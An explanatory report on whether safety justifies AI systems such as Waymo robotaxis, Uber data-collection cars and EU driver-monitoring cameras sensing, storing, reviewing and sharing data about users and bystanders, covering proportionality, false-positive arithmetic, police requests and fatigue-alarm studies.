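# When safety arguments justify AI systems collecting more data about the people around them

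## The argument and how to test it

A driverless car must detect a pedestrian to avoid hitting them, but it doesn't need to keep the footage, which can't help that person once they have crossed. Companies still keep some footage for other safety reasons. Engineers can use it to train the next version of the software, and investigators can replay it after a crash. Keeping footage therefore needs a separate justification, because the need to detect pedestrians justifies only the live camera.

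Companies and governments have given safety as a reason for watching people more closely. Examples include cameras that watch a car's driver, software that scans private messages for child abuse images, checks on users' ages, and monitoring of chatbot conversations for signs of violence or suicide. AI companies also store customers' prompts to catch misuse, and the operators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) keep records of what the agents did. Many of the people in this data are bystanders, meaning people whose data an AI system takes in although they are not using it, such as a pedestrian in front of the car or a colleague whose email an agent reads.

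### Four premises

Uber makes the argument unusually openly. The company and its partners collect video from cameras on ordinary cars and share it with developers of self-driving software, without blurring faces. Uber's public notice *Responsibly collecting roadway data* says that human drivers use eye contact or a quick turn of the head to judge whether a pedestrian is about to cross, and that blurring would remove those cues. Uber concludes that keeping raw footage "widens safety margins", but gives no figures.

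For an argument of this kind to succeed, four things have to be true:

1. The data improves detection.
2. Better detection prevents harm.
3. No less intrusive means does as well.
4. The harm prevented outweighs the harm done.

Better detection does not necessarily reduce harm. A car's model might learn to recognise hesitant pedestrians, but this would prevent few collisions if the car already brakes for anyone near the kerb. A chatbot company might detect a suicidal message but have nobody ready to respond. Most of the published evidence concerns detection because it is easier to measure than injuries.

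The case for collecting more data depends on the marginal safety gain, which is the additional harm prevented compared with the next less intrusive option. Suppose that software trained on blurred footage avoids 95 of every 100 possible collisions and software trained on raw footage avoids 96. The benefit of using raw footage is the one additional collision avoided, not all 96. Even that small gain can matter a good deal, because one collision may kill someone. EDRi (2019), a European network of digital rights groups, wanted EU lawmakers to be required to make this comparison. It argued that no new measure should pass unless somebody had first assessed how well the existing ones work. That rule is hard to meet for a new technology, because the evidence may not exist until somebody has tried it.

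Researchers have tested the milder option in Uber's case, with mixed results. Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023), in *Zenseact Open Dataset*, trained two object detectors on original street images and on two anonymised versions, then tested them all on originals. They found no statistically significant loss from anonymisation. *R-LiViT* (2025) ran the same kind of test with three detectors at German road junctions. On a score from 0 to 100 for finding people, one detector reached 37.65 after training on original images and 37.55 after training on blurred ones, and the other two showed no significant difference either. But the cameras stood 4.5 metres up, so faces were already small in the original images.

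Uber's claim is about reading which way a person is looking, which is harder than finding the person. Blurring does hurt performance on this kind of task. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2023) found that blurring had little or no effect on models that outline objects in two driving datasets. But it badly hurt models that locate points on the body, such as eyes and shoulders, in a general photo collection where faces are more prominent.

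Replacing real heads with synthetic ones facing the same way is an option between keeping raw footage and blurring it. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) tested this by running a standard pose model on the original and altered frames and measuring how closely the results on the altered frames matched those on the originals. On the team's own recordings, blurred frames scored 54.1 out of 100 and frames with synthetic heads scored 79.6. On a public dataset, the scores were 39.9 and 68.3. Replacement protected privacy slightly less than blurring did, with face recognition software matching 6.2% of the replaced faces in the team's recordings to their originals, compared with 4.0% of the blurred ones. Replacement takes about seven seconds a frame, which is far too slow for a moving car but may be fast enough for footage that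 a company is about to store or share.

Uber has a point about head turns, but raw footage has to outperform footage with synthetic faces as well as blurred footage. None of these experiments counted collisions, so how much better raw footage would perform on the road is unknown.

European courts apply a similar chain called proportionality, a legal test of whether an intrusion serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and does no more harm than its benefits justify. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes in its *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) that suitability is very often easy to show. Necessity is harder to show, because a measure fails if a less restrictive one could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. This standard still favours the collector, since a measure does not fail merely because a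 milder option works nearly as well. The difference in effectiveness is considered in the final step, when harms are weighed against benefits. Some philosophers reject this weighing when the people harmed are not those who benefit. A related rule, data minimisation, allows an organisation to collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose.

### Sensing, storing, reviewing, sharing

"Collecting data" covers four acts that need separate justifications. A system senses when it takes in a signal and acts on it. Its operator may then store the signal, let a person look at it, or pass it to someone else. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats collection, storage, use and disclosure as separate limitations of the right to data protection, each of which must be necessary and proportional.

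People who live with these systems tend to treat different kinds of data collection as one. In the interviews for *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026), users of autonomous vehicles often justified the camera facing them with reasons that apply to the sensors facing the road. The car needs to sense the road to steer, but whether it should also monitor the driver's attention and whether anyone should keep the recording are separate questions.

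The least intrusive arrangement is closed-loop processing, in which a device uses sensor data internally, deletes it immediately, and lets no one outside access it. Every other arrangement involves retention, meaning that someone keeps data after the system no longer needs it to act. Business customers of AI companies can sometimes avoid this by contracting for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them.

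The European Court of Human Rights considered how much worse storing data is than sensing it in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about intelligence agencies that intercept communications in bulk. The court described an intrusion that grows by stages, rejecting the British government's argument that the only meaningful intrusion came when officials selected messages for examination. Interception followed by immediate discarding is not particularly significant, merely storing data about someone's private life is already an interference, and the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines the content. Secret state surveillance is very different from a taxi company's cameras, but the ordering carries over well, because a camera frame can embarrass someone later only if it is stored.

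How long the data is stored also matters. The EDPS tells lawmakers to justify a storage period with evidence and state it unambiguously, and says it is not enough to promise to delete data when it is "no longer required". Companies often promise little more than that. Uber keeps its road video for as long as necessary for its stated purposes. The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) lists factors that determine how long it keeps data, including legal duties, disputes and legitimate business purposes, but gives no number of days. Neither company breaches the EDPS guidance, which was written for legislators, but outsiders can't check whether a company deletes data on time if it hasn't stated a storage period.

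Human review can surprise even people who agreed to the sensing. According to Fortune (2026), two Swedish newspapers reported in February 2026 that workers at Sama, a Kenyan outsourcing firm, had described watching footage from Meta's camera glasses as part of data-labelling work. A lawsuit now challenges Meta's claims about the glasses' privacy. Such labelling may well improve a product, but the glasses can work without a stranger watching the footage.

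Sharing data increases the number of people who can find a new use for it. Using data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it is usually called function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, adds that the change is typically imperceptible as it happens, because each step looks like a small extension even though together the steps produce a system that does something different in kind. Sharing can also bring benefits. A partner company may use the data to build a better braking system, and the police may use it to solve a hit-and-run. But these are reasons for sharing the data, and a company cannot use its argument for sensing to justify sharing.

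### Why bystanders are different

Users can at least read the terms and leave if they dislike them, as a Waymo rider can by deleting their account. Pedestrians whom the same car films don't have that option.

*BLINDSPOT* (2025), a proposal for letting people signal their wishes to nearby cameras, defines a bystander as any non-user in view who has not explicitly consented. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of AI assistants and found that non-users also become involved when a user's data describes them or when the assistant's actions affect them. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle data about several people at once, starts from the fact that some of those people may not know their data is being shared. Fortune (2026) noted in July that someone wearing camera glasses may have agreed to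 let Meta review what they share with its AI, while the people in the picture may not have.

Bystanders have legal rights in some countries, but these rights are awkward to use. Waymo's request form for people in the United Kingdom requires a precise place, date and time, and in return Waymo supplies about 30 seconds of blurred video. Uber may ask for a further description if it cannot find the person. A bystander therefore has to notice the car, remember when it passed, and tell the company more about themselves to have a picture removed.

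The contrast between users and bystanders is complicated by the fact that users often have little freedom to leave, most obviously when an employee drives a company van with a camera in the cab. Bystanders may also have more to gain from safety than users do, since the pedestrian is the one the car might kill. But a company cannot claim that bystanders consented, so the safety argument alone has to justify collecting their data.

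### How many flags are correct

Several of these systems look for rare events, such as a planned attack or a hijacked AI agent, and flag whatever looks dangerous. A false positive is a harmless person or event that the system flags. How many of the flags are right depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of all people or events that really are of the dangerous kind. Sensitivity is the share of the dangerous ones that the system catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then:

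share of flags that are correct = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a hypothetical service has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are planning violence, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 90 of those 100 users, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 8% of its 1,089 flags would be correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share to only 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Anyone who wants more data to improve such a detector should therefore say which of the two rates it will improve.

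More data can even make detection worse. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models software that checks *k* attributes of a person, each of which matches an innocent person with probability *p*. An innocent person then matches *k* × *p* attributes by chance on average, so checking twice as many attributes doubles that number. The operator can require more matches before flagging someone, but if the threshold is high enough, the software will also miss real targets.

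When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false, even if it does well on standard tests. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares software that looks for AI agents an attacker has taken over. When 2% of runs were attacks, one detector that looked good on a standard accuracy measure raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. More than half of another detector's alerts were correct at the 2% rate, so the problem varies a great deal with the tool. Test results can hide the problem because, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does.

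*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) concludes from the same arithmetic that even extremely accurate mass surveillance is bound to produce many false positives. This is very nearly right at a large enough scale, but such systems can still be useful. In the invented example, a reviewer who reads only flagged accounts would find about one dangerous account in every twelve, compared with one in a thousand from random checks. Much also depends on what happens to the other 999 people. A second automatic check would affect them little, while a visit from the police may harm them a lot. What the software looks for matters too. Hash matching, which finds copies of known images by comparing digital fingerprints, is a much narrower task than judging whether an unfamiliar message is a threat, so the error rate for one cannot be used for the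 other.

### Five questions

Each question below takes up a place where the safety argument can fail.

1. How large is the gain? The best answer counts harm prevented, compared with the next less intrusive option. A detection score is weaker evidence.
2. How much of the gain needs storage? Some of it comes from sensing alone, and closed-loop processing would keep that part.
3. How many people does the system wrongly flag? Both the number and the share of flags matter, and so does what happens to a person after a flag.
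4. What else do people use the data for? Actual later uses are better evidence than a privacy policy's list of permitted ones.
5. Who controls the data? Somebody decides how long to keep it, who may look at it and whether a new use is acceptable, and the people in the data may or may not have a say.

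## Driverless taxis that record the street

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now runs it in more than ten American cities. Its cars have a long, well-documented safety record, which makes them the best available test of how far such a record justifies keeping footage of bystanders.

### What the cars sense

A Waymo car has exterior cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The Jaguars that make up most of the fleet have as many as 29 cameras. The newer Ojai has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidar units, according to The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026). Exterior microphones detect sirens, and Waymo says it has safeguards to limit how much human speech they pick up.

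A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres every second, so it has to react before a pedestrian is in its path. The software has to find each person, estimate their distance and speed, and predict where they might be over the next few seconds. If one of those predicted paths crosses the car's own, the car slows or steers away. A single frame doesn't show whether someone at the kerb is walking or standing still, so the car has to hold a few seconds of data in memory, but it doesn't have to know who anyone is. According to Waymo's help page *Cameras inside the car*, the company did not design its systems to identify individuals from the outside cameras.

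Inside its taxis, Waymo records video throughout each trip but records sound only when a rider calls support or turns on the microphones. The cabin cameras look for unbuckled seat belts, smoking, lost property and mess. Staff may review the video after a problem and can watch live in urgent cases, but Waymo told the magazine WIRED that it does not use facial recognition (*Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars*).

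This monitoring lets the company check on passengers, as a driver would in the rear-view mirror, but it doesn't help the car avoid pedestrians. Regulators can add to the pressure for it. California's utilities commission, which licenses the taxis, wanted to know how Waymo stops children from riding alone, and the company filed extra information on its procedures, according to a letter from the CPUC (2026).

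### Which uses need a recording

Waymo's stated reasons for using camera data include mapping local roads, testing and improving the cars, and handling complaints and disputes. These purposes require very different amounts of stored footage.

Training is the strongest reason to keep a large archive. Engineers can replay a difficult scene through new software to see whether it would have behaved better, and they can add rare scenes to the training data. A child running out from behind a parked van may appear once in a great many hours of driving, and nobody can predict when. That is a good reason to record widely and then select the useful scenes, but a much weaker reason to keep the hours in which nothing happened.

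Some of the selected scenes could be kept as tracks instead of video. Tracks record each road user's position, speed and outline over time. A prediction model can learn a good deal from them, and they reveal far less about a person than a picture does. But Uber's case for unblurred faces depends on glances and head turns, which tracks don't capture, so some video would probably still be useful.

Crash investigators need recordings of the seconds before and after an impact. A car could continuously overwrite its recordings and save a clip only when it detects a collision or brakes hard. In a 2026 investigation, NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, asked Waymo for video of each incident. Waymo also uses recordings to count its own crashes properly. Its researchers review video to see whether an airbag went off in a third vehicle, and they use sensor measurements to estimate how sharply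 each collision changed a vehicle's speed. In 41% of the collisions analysed with these measurements, the change was under one mile an hour.

A car that saves clips only when triggered won't keep footage of events it fails to detect. A cyclist might swerve to avoid a Waymo, fall without touching it, and complain two weeks later. Keeping all footage for a few weeks would cover many such complaints, so disputes are a reason to keep everything for a while, though hardly indefinitely.

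Waymo's privacy policy doesn't separate these uses either. It includes conducting investigations and improving products in a single list of reasons for keeping data, and it sets no fixed storage period. Since product improvement has no end point, it could justify keeping data indefinitely.

The sharing terms are also broad. Waymo may pass personal data to contractors, to a company that buys the business, and to authorities with a legal demand. Where the law permits, it may also disclose data to protect the "rights, property, or safety" of itself, its customers or others, which would seem to allow disclosure to the police without a warrant. Google gets no general access to the data. Advertising partners may receive identifiers and records of online activity, a category that doesn't include cabin video. Hawkins's *Waymo: ‘no plans’ to use in-car camera data for targeted ads* reports that, after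 an unreleased page of the policy raised questions about cabin video, a spokesperson said Waymo had "no plans" to use it to train AI for targeted adverts.

Waymo acknowledges that the footage it records in Europe may include bystanders' faces and number plates. For mapping and testing, it relies on what data protection law calls a legitimate interest, so it has to weigh its own interest against the bystanders'. The United Kingdom makes an exception for data that a company needs to prevent, detect or investigate a crime, and Waymo states that it does not have to carry out the balancing test in those cases. British pedestrians therefore lose the protection of that test when the footage is used for policing rather than road safety.

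### The safety record

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the human benchmark. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected at the benchmark rate. The count includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

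The size of the safety benefit depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and annual mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They then raised the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison for crashes causing serious injury or death uses no such correction and shows a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes.

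The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat than a sober person in a new car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims across 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. An earlier peer-reviewed study led by Swiss Re found no bodily injury claims, but it covered only 3.8 million miles.

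The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its researchers went through the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and an injury crash rate 81% below, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

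The results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher on a small sample. The researchers could calculate these rates only for Waymo because its competitors don't publish their driverless mileage.

The evidence has gaps that more miles may fill. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its mileage data are annual averages, so it can't adjust for time of day. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Still, the results from a peer-reviewed method, insurance claims and an outside study agree, which is strong evidence that the benefit is real and large.

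### How much of the gain comes from storage

All of these studies compare a Waymo with a human driver. Measuring how much stored recordings add to safety would require comparing Waymos whose developers had kept different amounts of footage, and no published study does this.

The types of crash offer some evidence about live sensing. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS findings, reports that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. This is roughly what one would expect from a driver who looks in every direction and never gets tired or drunk.

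A driverless taxi's sensors are useful only if its software can interpret what they detect, and that software was trained on recordings. In that sense, stored recordings contributed to nearly all of the safety gain. But those recordings have already been used, so the case for storing another year of street video depends on how much it would add.

Waymo's results over time are weak evidence of whether recorded footage improves safety, because they don't isolate its effect. A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 85% fewer serious crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. After more than 200 million further miles, the reduction in pedestrian injury crashes was almost the same, at 93%, but the reduction in serious crashes had risen to 95%. Better software may explain that rise, but so may chance, because serious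 crashes are rare. The later totals also include new cities and the earlier miles.

### Police requests

Police also use the recordings. Police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had served search warrants for Waymo footage by 2023, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. In April 2025 the Los Angeles police posted a Waymo clip on YouTube that shows a human driver hitting a pedestrian and leaving, and asked the public to help identify the driver. The bystander in that footage was the victim and stood to gain from the recording.

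Nobody outside the company knows how often this happens. At least nine warrants have come to light, but gag orders hide the full number, according to Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*. Google's transparency report covers Waymo but combines it with Google's other platforms. Together they received nearly 290,000 government requests in the first half of 2025, and some data was disclosed in more than 80% of cases, according to Neuman (2026) in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. Only a separate count for Waymo would show whether police use the cars occasionally or routinely.

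Waymo's stated policy is fairly protective. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would challenge, limit or reject requests that lack a valid legal basis, such as a warrant or court order, and would push back on overly broad ones, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. She still described the policy that way in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*. A warrant requirement means a judge reviews the request first, but it doesn't let Waymo refuse a valid warrant for footage it has, so how much footage the company stores matters more than its willingness to resist requests.

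Demonstrators vandalised Waymo cars during the 2025 Los Angeles protests against immigration raids, apparently because they thought police might use the cars' video. Neuman found no evidence that police had used it. Gizmodo wrote that police had used Waymo footage in protest investigations, but named no case.

### Two teenagers and a burglar

On 6 July 2026, two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, were drinking in the back of a Waymo and using toy guns to shoot soft, water-filled pellets out of it. Waymo's remote staff called the police, gave them the car's location and steered it into a car park. According to The Next Web, a staff member told the teenagers that the car had mechanical trouble, apparently to keep them there. Officers arrived with a police dog and pointed their weapons at the car. They detained the pair, then released them to their parents without arresting them.

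The alert was partly right, because the riders were underage and drinking, and firing anything from a moving car can frighten or hurt people. But a police spokesperson told Neuman that the call was about a "firearm" being shot from a moving vehicle, and there was no firearm. This false positive put two children in front of drawn guns. A human taxi driver might have made the same mistake, but would have been close enough to check.

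Neuman's interviewees accepted some monitoring. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, compared the cabin camera to a driver glancing in the mirror and thought some supervision made sense. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, pointed out that laws already give carriers duties to report or protect. He thought the danger was that companies could use these duties as a pretext to accumulate identifiable data for unspecified later purposes.

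The live video was enough to raise the alarm in San Mateo. The stored cabin recording mattered only afterwards, when police waited for it before deciding on charges, FindLaw reported.

By contrast, a Waymo's cameras did not help police find a burglar in San Francisco. In January 2026 somebody took a Waymo to a yoga studio, stole an armful of men's shorts and left in the same car. Police served a warrant on Waymo in April. By then the company no longer had the cabin video, and the faces in its outside footage were blurred, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, which is quoted in Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi*. The rider's account details did not help either, and police had not found the burglar as of June.

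So Waymo had deleted video of at least one ordinary trip within about three months, which is more than its privacy policy commits it to. Carscoops' *A Thief’s Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* states that Waymo always blurs faces from its outside cameras, but the Chronicle describes blurring only in the footage from this case and in the images that Waymo releases to researchers. If Waymo also blurs faces in its training data, it built its safety record without the raw faces that Uber calls necessary, but the Chronicle's account doesn't show what Waymo's own engineers use.

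Deletion had a drawback here, since a stored image of the passenger's face might have solved the crime. The thief took only a few pairs of shorts, but the next passenger to escape this way may have done something much worse. Police can sometimes act without stored images. In Los Angeles in 2025, officers chased a Waymo carrying a man suspected of robbing a grocery shop, and the car pulled over when they switched on their emergency lights.

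### Tesla's cameras

Tesla, which collects footage from privately owned cars, shows how employees can misuse such data. In April 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared images from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees described a video of a naked man approaching a car and another of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla employed people to label such footage to train its driving software, which is a real safety purpose, but that work also gave them access to images they then shared for jokes and gossip. Within days of the report, an owner filed a proposed class action in California, and two US senators asked Tesla for an explanation.

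The Dutch data protection authority looked at a different Tesla feature, Sentry Mode, which uses a parked car's outside cameras to guard against theft and vandalism. The cameras had been filming passers-by continuously and storing an hour of video at a time. During the inquiry, Tesla changed the feature so that cars responded only to touch by default, flashed their headlights to show they were filming, and kept at most ten minutes of video. The authority closed the case in February 2023 without a fine, partly because it held the car's owner, not Tesla, legally responsible for the recordings.

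The inquiry led to a less intrusive design on the road without banning the camera. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether thefts rose afterwards, so it's unknown how much the extra fifty minutes had improved security. Police can still obtain footage that stays in the car. According to the Chronicle, San Francisco police sometimes get a warrant to tow a car that may have recorded a crime so that they don't lose the video.

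### Keep the recordings or delete them

The argument for keeping footage is that the benefit is large compared with the harm to bystanders. If stored recordings helped prevent only one in twenty of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, that would still be about 42 crashes, some involving people on foot, and the number would grow with the fleet. Most bystanders lose very little when a computer stores a few seconds of them crossing a road. Engineers also can't tell today which scene will expose a fault in next year's software, so deleting footage early may remove a clip they later need.

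Recordings also let outsiders hold Waymo to account. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, there's no driver to question, and the cyclist may remember nothing. Without the video, the regulator and the injured person would depend on Waymo's description of what happened. A privacy rule that made Waymo delete footage quickly could end up protecting the company from scrutiny.

Opponents can accept most of this and still deny that it justifies the archive Waymo is free to build. Accountability justifies keeping clips of crashes and complaints, and engineering justifies keeping selected scenes, perhaps with synthetic faces in place of real ones. Neither justifies keeping identifiable video of an uneventful street for as long as a company finds it useful. Such video has little safety value, but it can show who visited a clinic or joined a march. A company's promise to resist broad warrants is weak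 protection, because a court can overrule the company and a new owner or management can drop the promise. In the yoga studio case, the police could not get the passenger's face from the cabin video because Waymo no longer had the footage.

On the present evidence, the first argument is stronger for crashes, near misses and rare scenes, and the second is stronger for routine footage. The estimate of one in twenty is invented, and the true figure might change this conclusion. Waymo is well placed to find that figure. It could train one version of its software on all the data it holds and another on selected scenes with altered faces, then run both through the same simulated streets and count the collisions.

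## Cameras that watch the driver

Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2026 has to track where its driver is looking, and truck drivers usually have to accept whatever camera their employer installs. European law requires the car to process the data internally and delete it, while some fleet systems report to a manager. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much safety is lost by keeping the data inside the car.

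### From eyelids to alarms

A driver-monitoring camera usually sits on or near the dashboard and lights the driver's face with infrared, which works at night and passes through most sunglasses. Software finds the face in each frame, then estimates which way the head is pointing, where the eyes are looking and how far the eyelids are open. It needs both head and eyes because people can look away by turning the whole head, which engineers call an "owl" movement, or by moving only the eyes, which they call a "lizard" movement. A lizard glance at a phone is easy to miss because the driver's face still points at the road.

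The software detects distraction by timing how long the driver looks away from the road, and drowsiness by timing how long the eyelids stay shut. Guardian, a system that the Australian company Seeing Machines sells to truck fleets, counts a fatigue event when the eyes have been closed for at least 1.5 seconds. A truck at 80 km/h covers about 33 metres in that time.

The vehicle can do all of this itself and discard each frame within seconds. Developing the software requires stored footage, and Seeing Machines trained Guardian on a database of more than 500 drowsy drivers. But a company can record volunteers for this, so it doesn't need to store footage from every vehicle it equips.

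### The European rule

The European Union's Regulation 2019/2144 requires vehicles to warn drivers who are drowsy or distracted. The drowsiness warning has been compulsory in all new vehicles since July 2024, and carmakers can base it on steering patterns instead of a camera. The distraction warning became compulsory in all new cars and vans on 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The distraction system has to follow the driver's gaze, so in practice it needs a camera.

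The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets out the detailed requirements. The system responds when the driver looks at an area more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as their lap or the gear lever. At 50 km/h or more, the car must give a warning after 3.5 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 50 metres in that time. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the warning must come after 6 seconds. Carmakers may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance. The warning combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

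Looking through the windscreen doesn't count as distraction under this rule, so a driver could read a phone mounted in front of it without hearing a warning. Euro NCAP, which gives cars safety ratings, has a stricter protocol that took effect in January 2026. According to *Safety Use Case Analysis and Likely Benefits of DMS*, by Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues, carmakers earn points for detecting phones held at road level, short glances that add up to ten seconds in any thirty, and signs of drink or drugs. Once the system detects a problem, it also makes the automatic braking and lane-keeping more sensitive. If the driver stops responding, the car can stop itself. The protocol is voluntary, but a car can't get five stars without driver monitoring.

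The 2019 regulation also requires that data from the two warning systems "not be accessible or made available to third parties at any time", and that the car delete it immediately after processing. The car may hold the few seconds of data it needs to time a glance, but it may not keep a log of where the driver looked last week or send clips to an insurer or an employer. This clause doesn't specify whether the carmaker counts as a third party, but immediate deletion should leave the carmaker with nothing to collect. The Commission's annexes also prohibit the system from identifying anyone in the vehicle, including passengers.

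This protects people better than Waymo's promise to resist broad warrants, but crash investigators can't check whether the driver was looking at the road. The regulation provides a separate device for them, the event data recorder, which stores the car's speed, braking and the state of its safety systems around a collision. The recorder may not store anything that identifies the car or its owner, and authorities may use its data only for accident research and analysis. Legislators therefore set separate storage rules for warning drivers and for investigating crashes.

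The clause covers only the two compulsory systems. If an employer mounts another camera in the cab, general data protection law applies, but the immediate-deletion rule does not. Privacy advocates are wary of always-on cabin cameras even when the design rules out recording, according to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026). One reason for concern is that a future parliament could permit recording in cars that people already own, which might require only a software update.

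### What the alarm does by itself

The largest study of driver alarms used Guardian in 342 trucks at one Australian freight company between 2011 and 2015, covering about 80 million kilometres. At first, the cameras detected fatigue without alerting anyone. The company then turned on an alarm that sounded in the cab and vibrated the seat. The alarm alone reduced fatigue events by 66.2%, according to *The importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025), a Seeing Machines leaflet that summarises the results.

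A much smaller trial found a similar effect. Researchers followed 21 Australian drivers for four weeks, with the alarms on for only part of the time, and recorded 2,734 drives. Fitzharris and colleagues report that drivers had 55% fewer fatigue events and braked hard 48% less often with the alarms on. The Australian motoring organisation NRMA, in *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), says that what appears to be the same trial was randomised. That makes it better designed than the freight study, though 21 drivers are too few for a precise estimate. Motoring clubs paid for the research programme, according to the Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles*, whereas Seeing Machines funded the freight study and employed one of its authors.

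Neither study measured crashes. Fewer long eyelid closures very probably mean fewer crashes, but crashes could fall by less than 55% or 66%, because many tired drivers wake up in time anyway.

Alarms seem to work less well on habits. *On the impact of advanced driver assistance systems on driving distraction* (2023) followed 373 van drivers in Ireland for about a million trips. More than half of the drivers came to trigger at least 50% fewer inattention, collision and lane warnings, although the first two took six months to fall that far. But the paper reports that the warnings had little effect on phone use or tired driving. The tiredness result conflicts with the Australian ones, perhaps because the Irish system relied on different warnings. The phone result is more worrying for the European rule, since a phone in the lap is one of the main things it should catch.

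The Australian programme also tested several less intrusive options. Turning on a car's lane departure warning, which doesn't need to film the driver, did not reduce drowsiness or hazardous driving. A steering wheel that measures heart rate lost so much data when drivers moved their hands that it never raised a fatigue alarm. A three-minute reaction test on a tablet before the drive did much better. Drivers who failed it later had about nine more lane deviations and as many as 24 more near-crashes than those who passed.

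An employer could therefore identify many tired drivers before they set out, without filming anyone. The strongest argument for the camera is that the test can't detect a driver who becomes drowsy six hours later. A fleet could use both, but it should count only the events the test would have missed as the camera's added safety benefit. The published results don't separate those events from the rest.

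### What telling the employer adds

In the last stage of the freight study, the company's dispatchers also heard about each fatigue event as it happened and could phone the driver, suggest a break or send a replacement. Fatigue events were 94% below the silent-stage level per hour of driving, or 95% per kilometre. The alarm alone had reduced them by about 66%.

The additional 28 events per hundred are the best available estimate of what sharing adds, and they are a lot to give up. An alarm may wake a driver for a minute, but the driver is still just as tired and has the same delivery to make, whereas a dispatcher can change the schedule. The Irish study also suggests that sharing helps. Monitoring combined with coaching and rewards cut harsh acceleration by 76% and harsh braking by 65%, and a coach presumably has to know how someone drives.

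However, the freight company's arrangement involved sharing more data than this explanation requires. In all three stages, staff at Seeing Machines' monitoring centre watched a three-second clip of each suspected event to confirm it, and the freight company could get the footage. The dispatcher only needed to know which truck had a tired driver, and a short message could have told them that without anyone having to keep the video afterwards. Human checking stops false alarms from reaching the driver's boss, but it also requires a stranger to watch the driver's face. The cab alarm went off without waiting for the check, so a closed-loop system could have sounded it too.

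The figure of 28 may also be too high. The stages came one after another, and the company may have changed other things in the meantime. Only 16 trucks were present in all three stages, although their results were slightly better than the fleet's. The researchers didn't know who was driving each truck, so they couldn't tell whether drivers had become less tired or the company had moved some of them to other work. The company also had well-established safety programmes, whereas drivers at a company that punished them for each alert might cover the camera.

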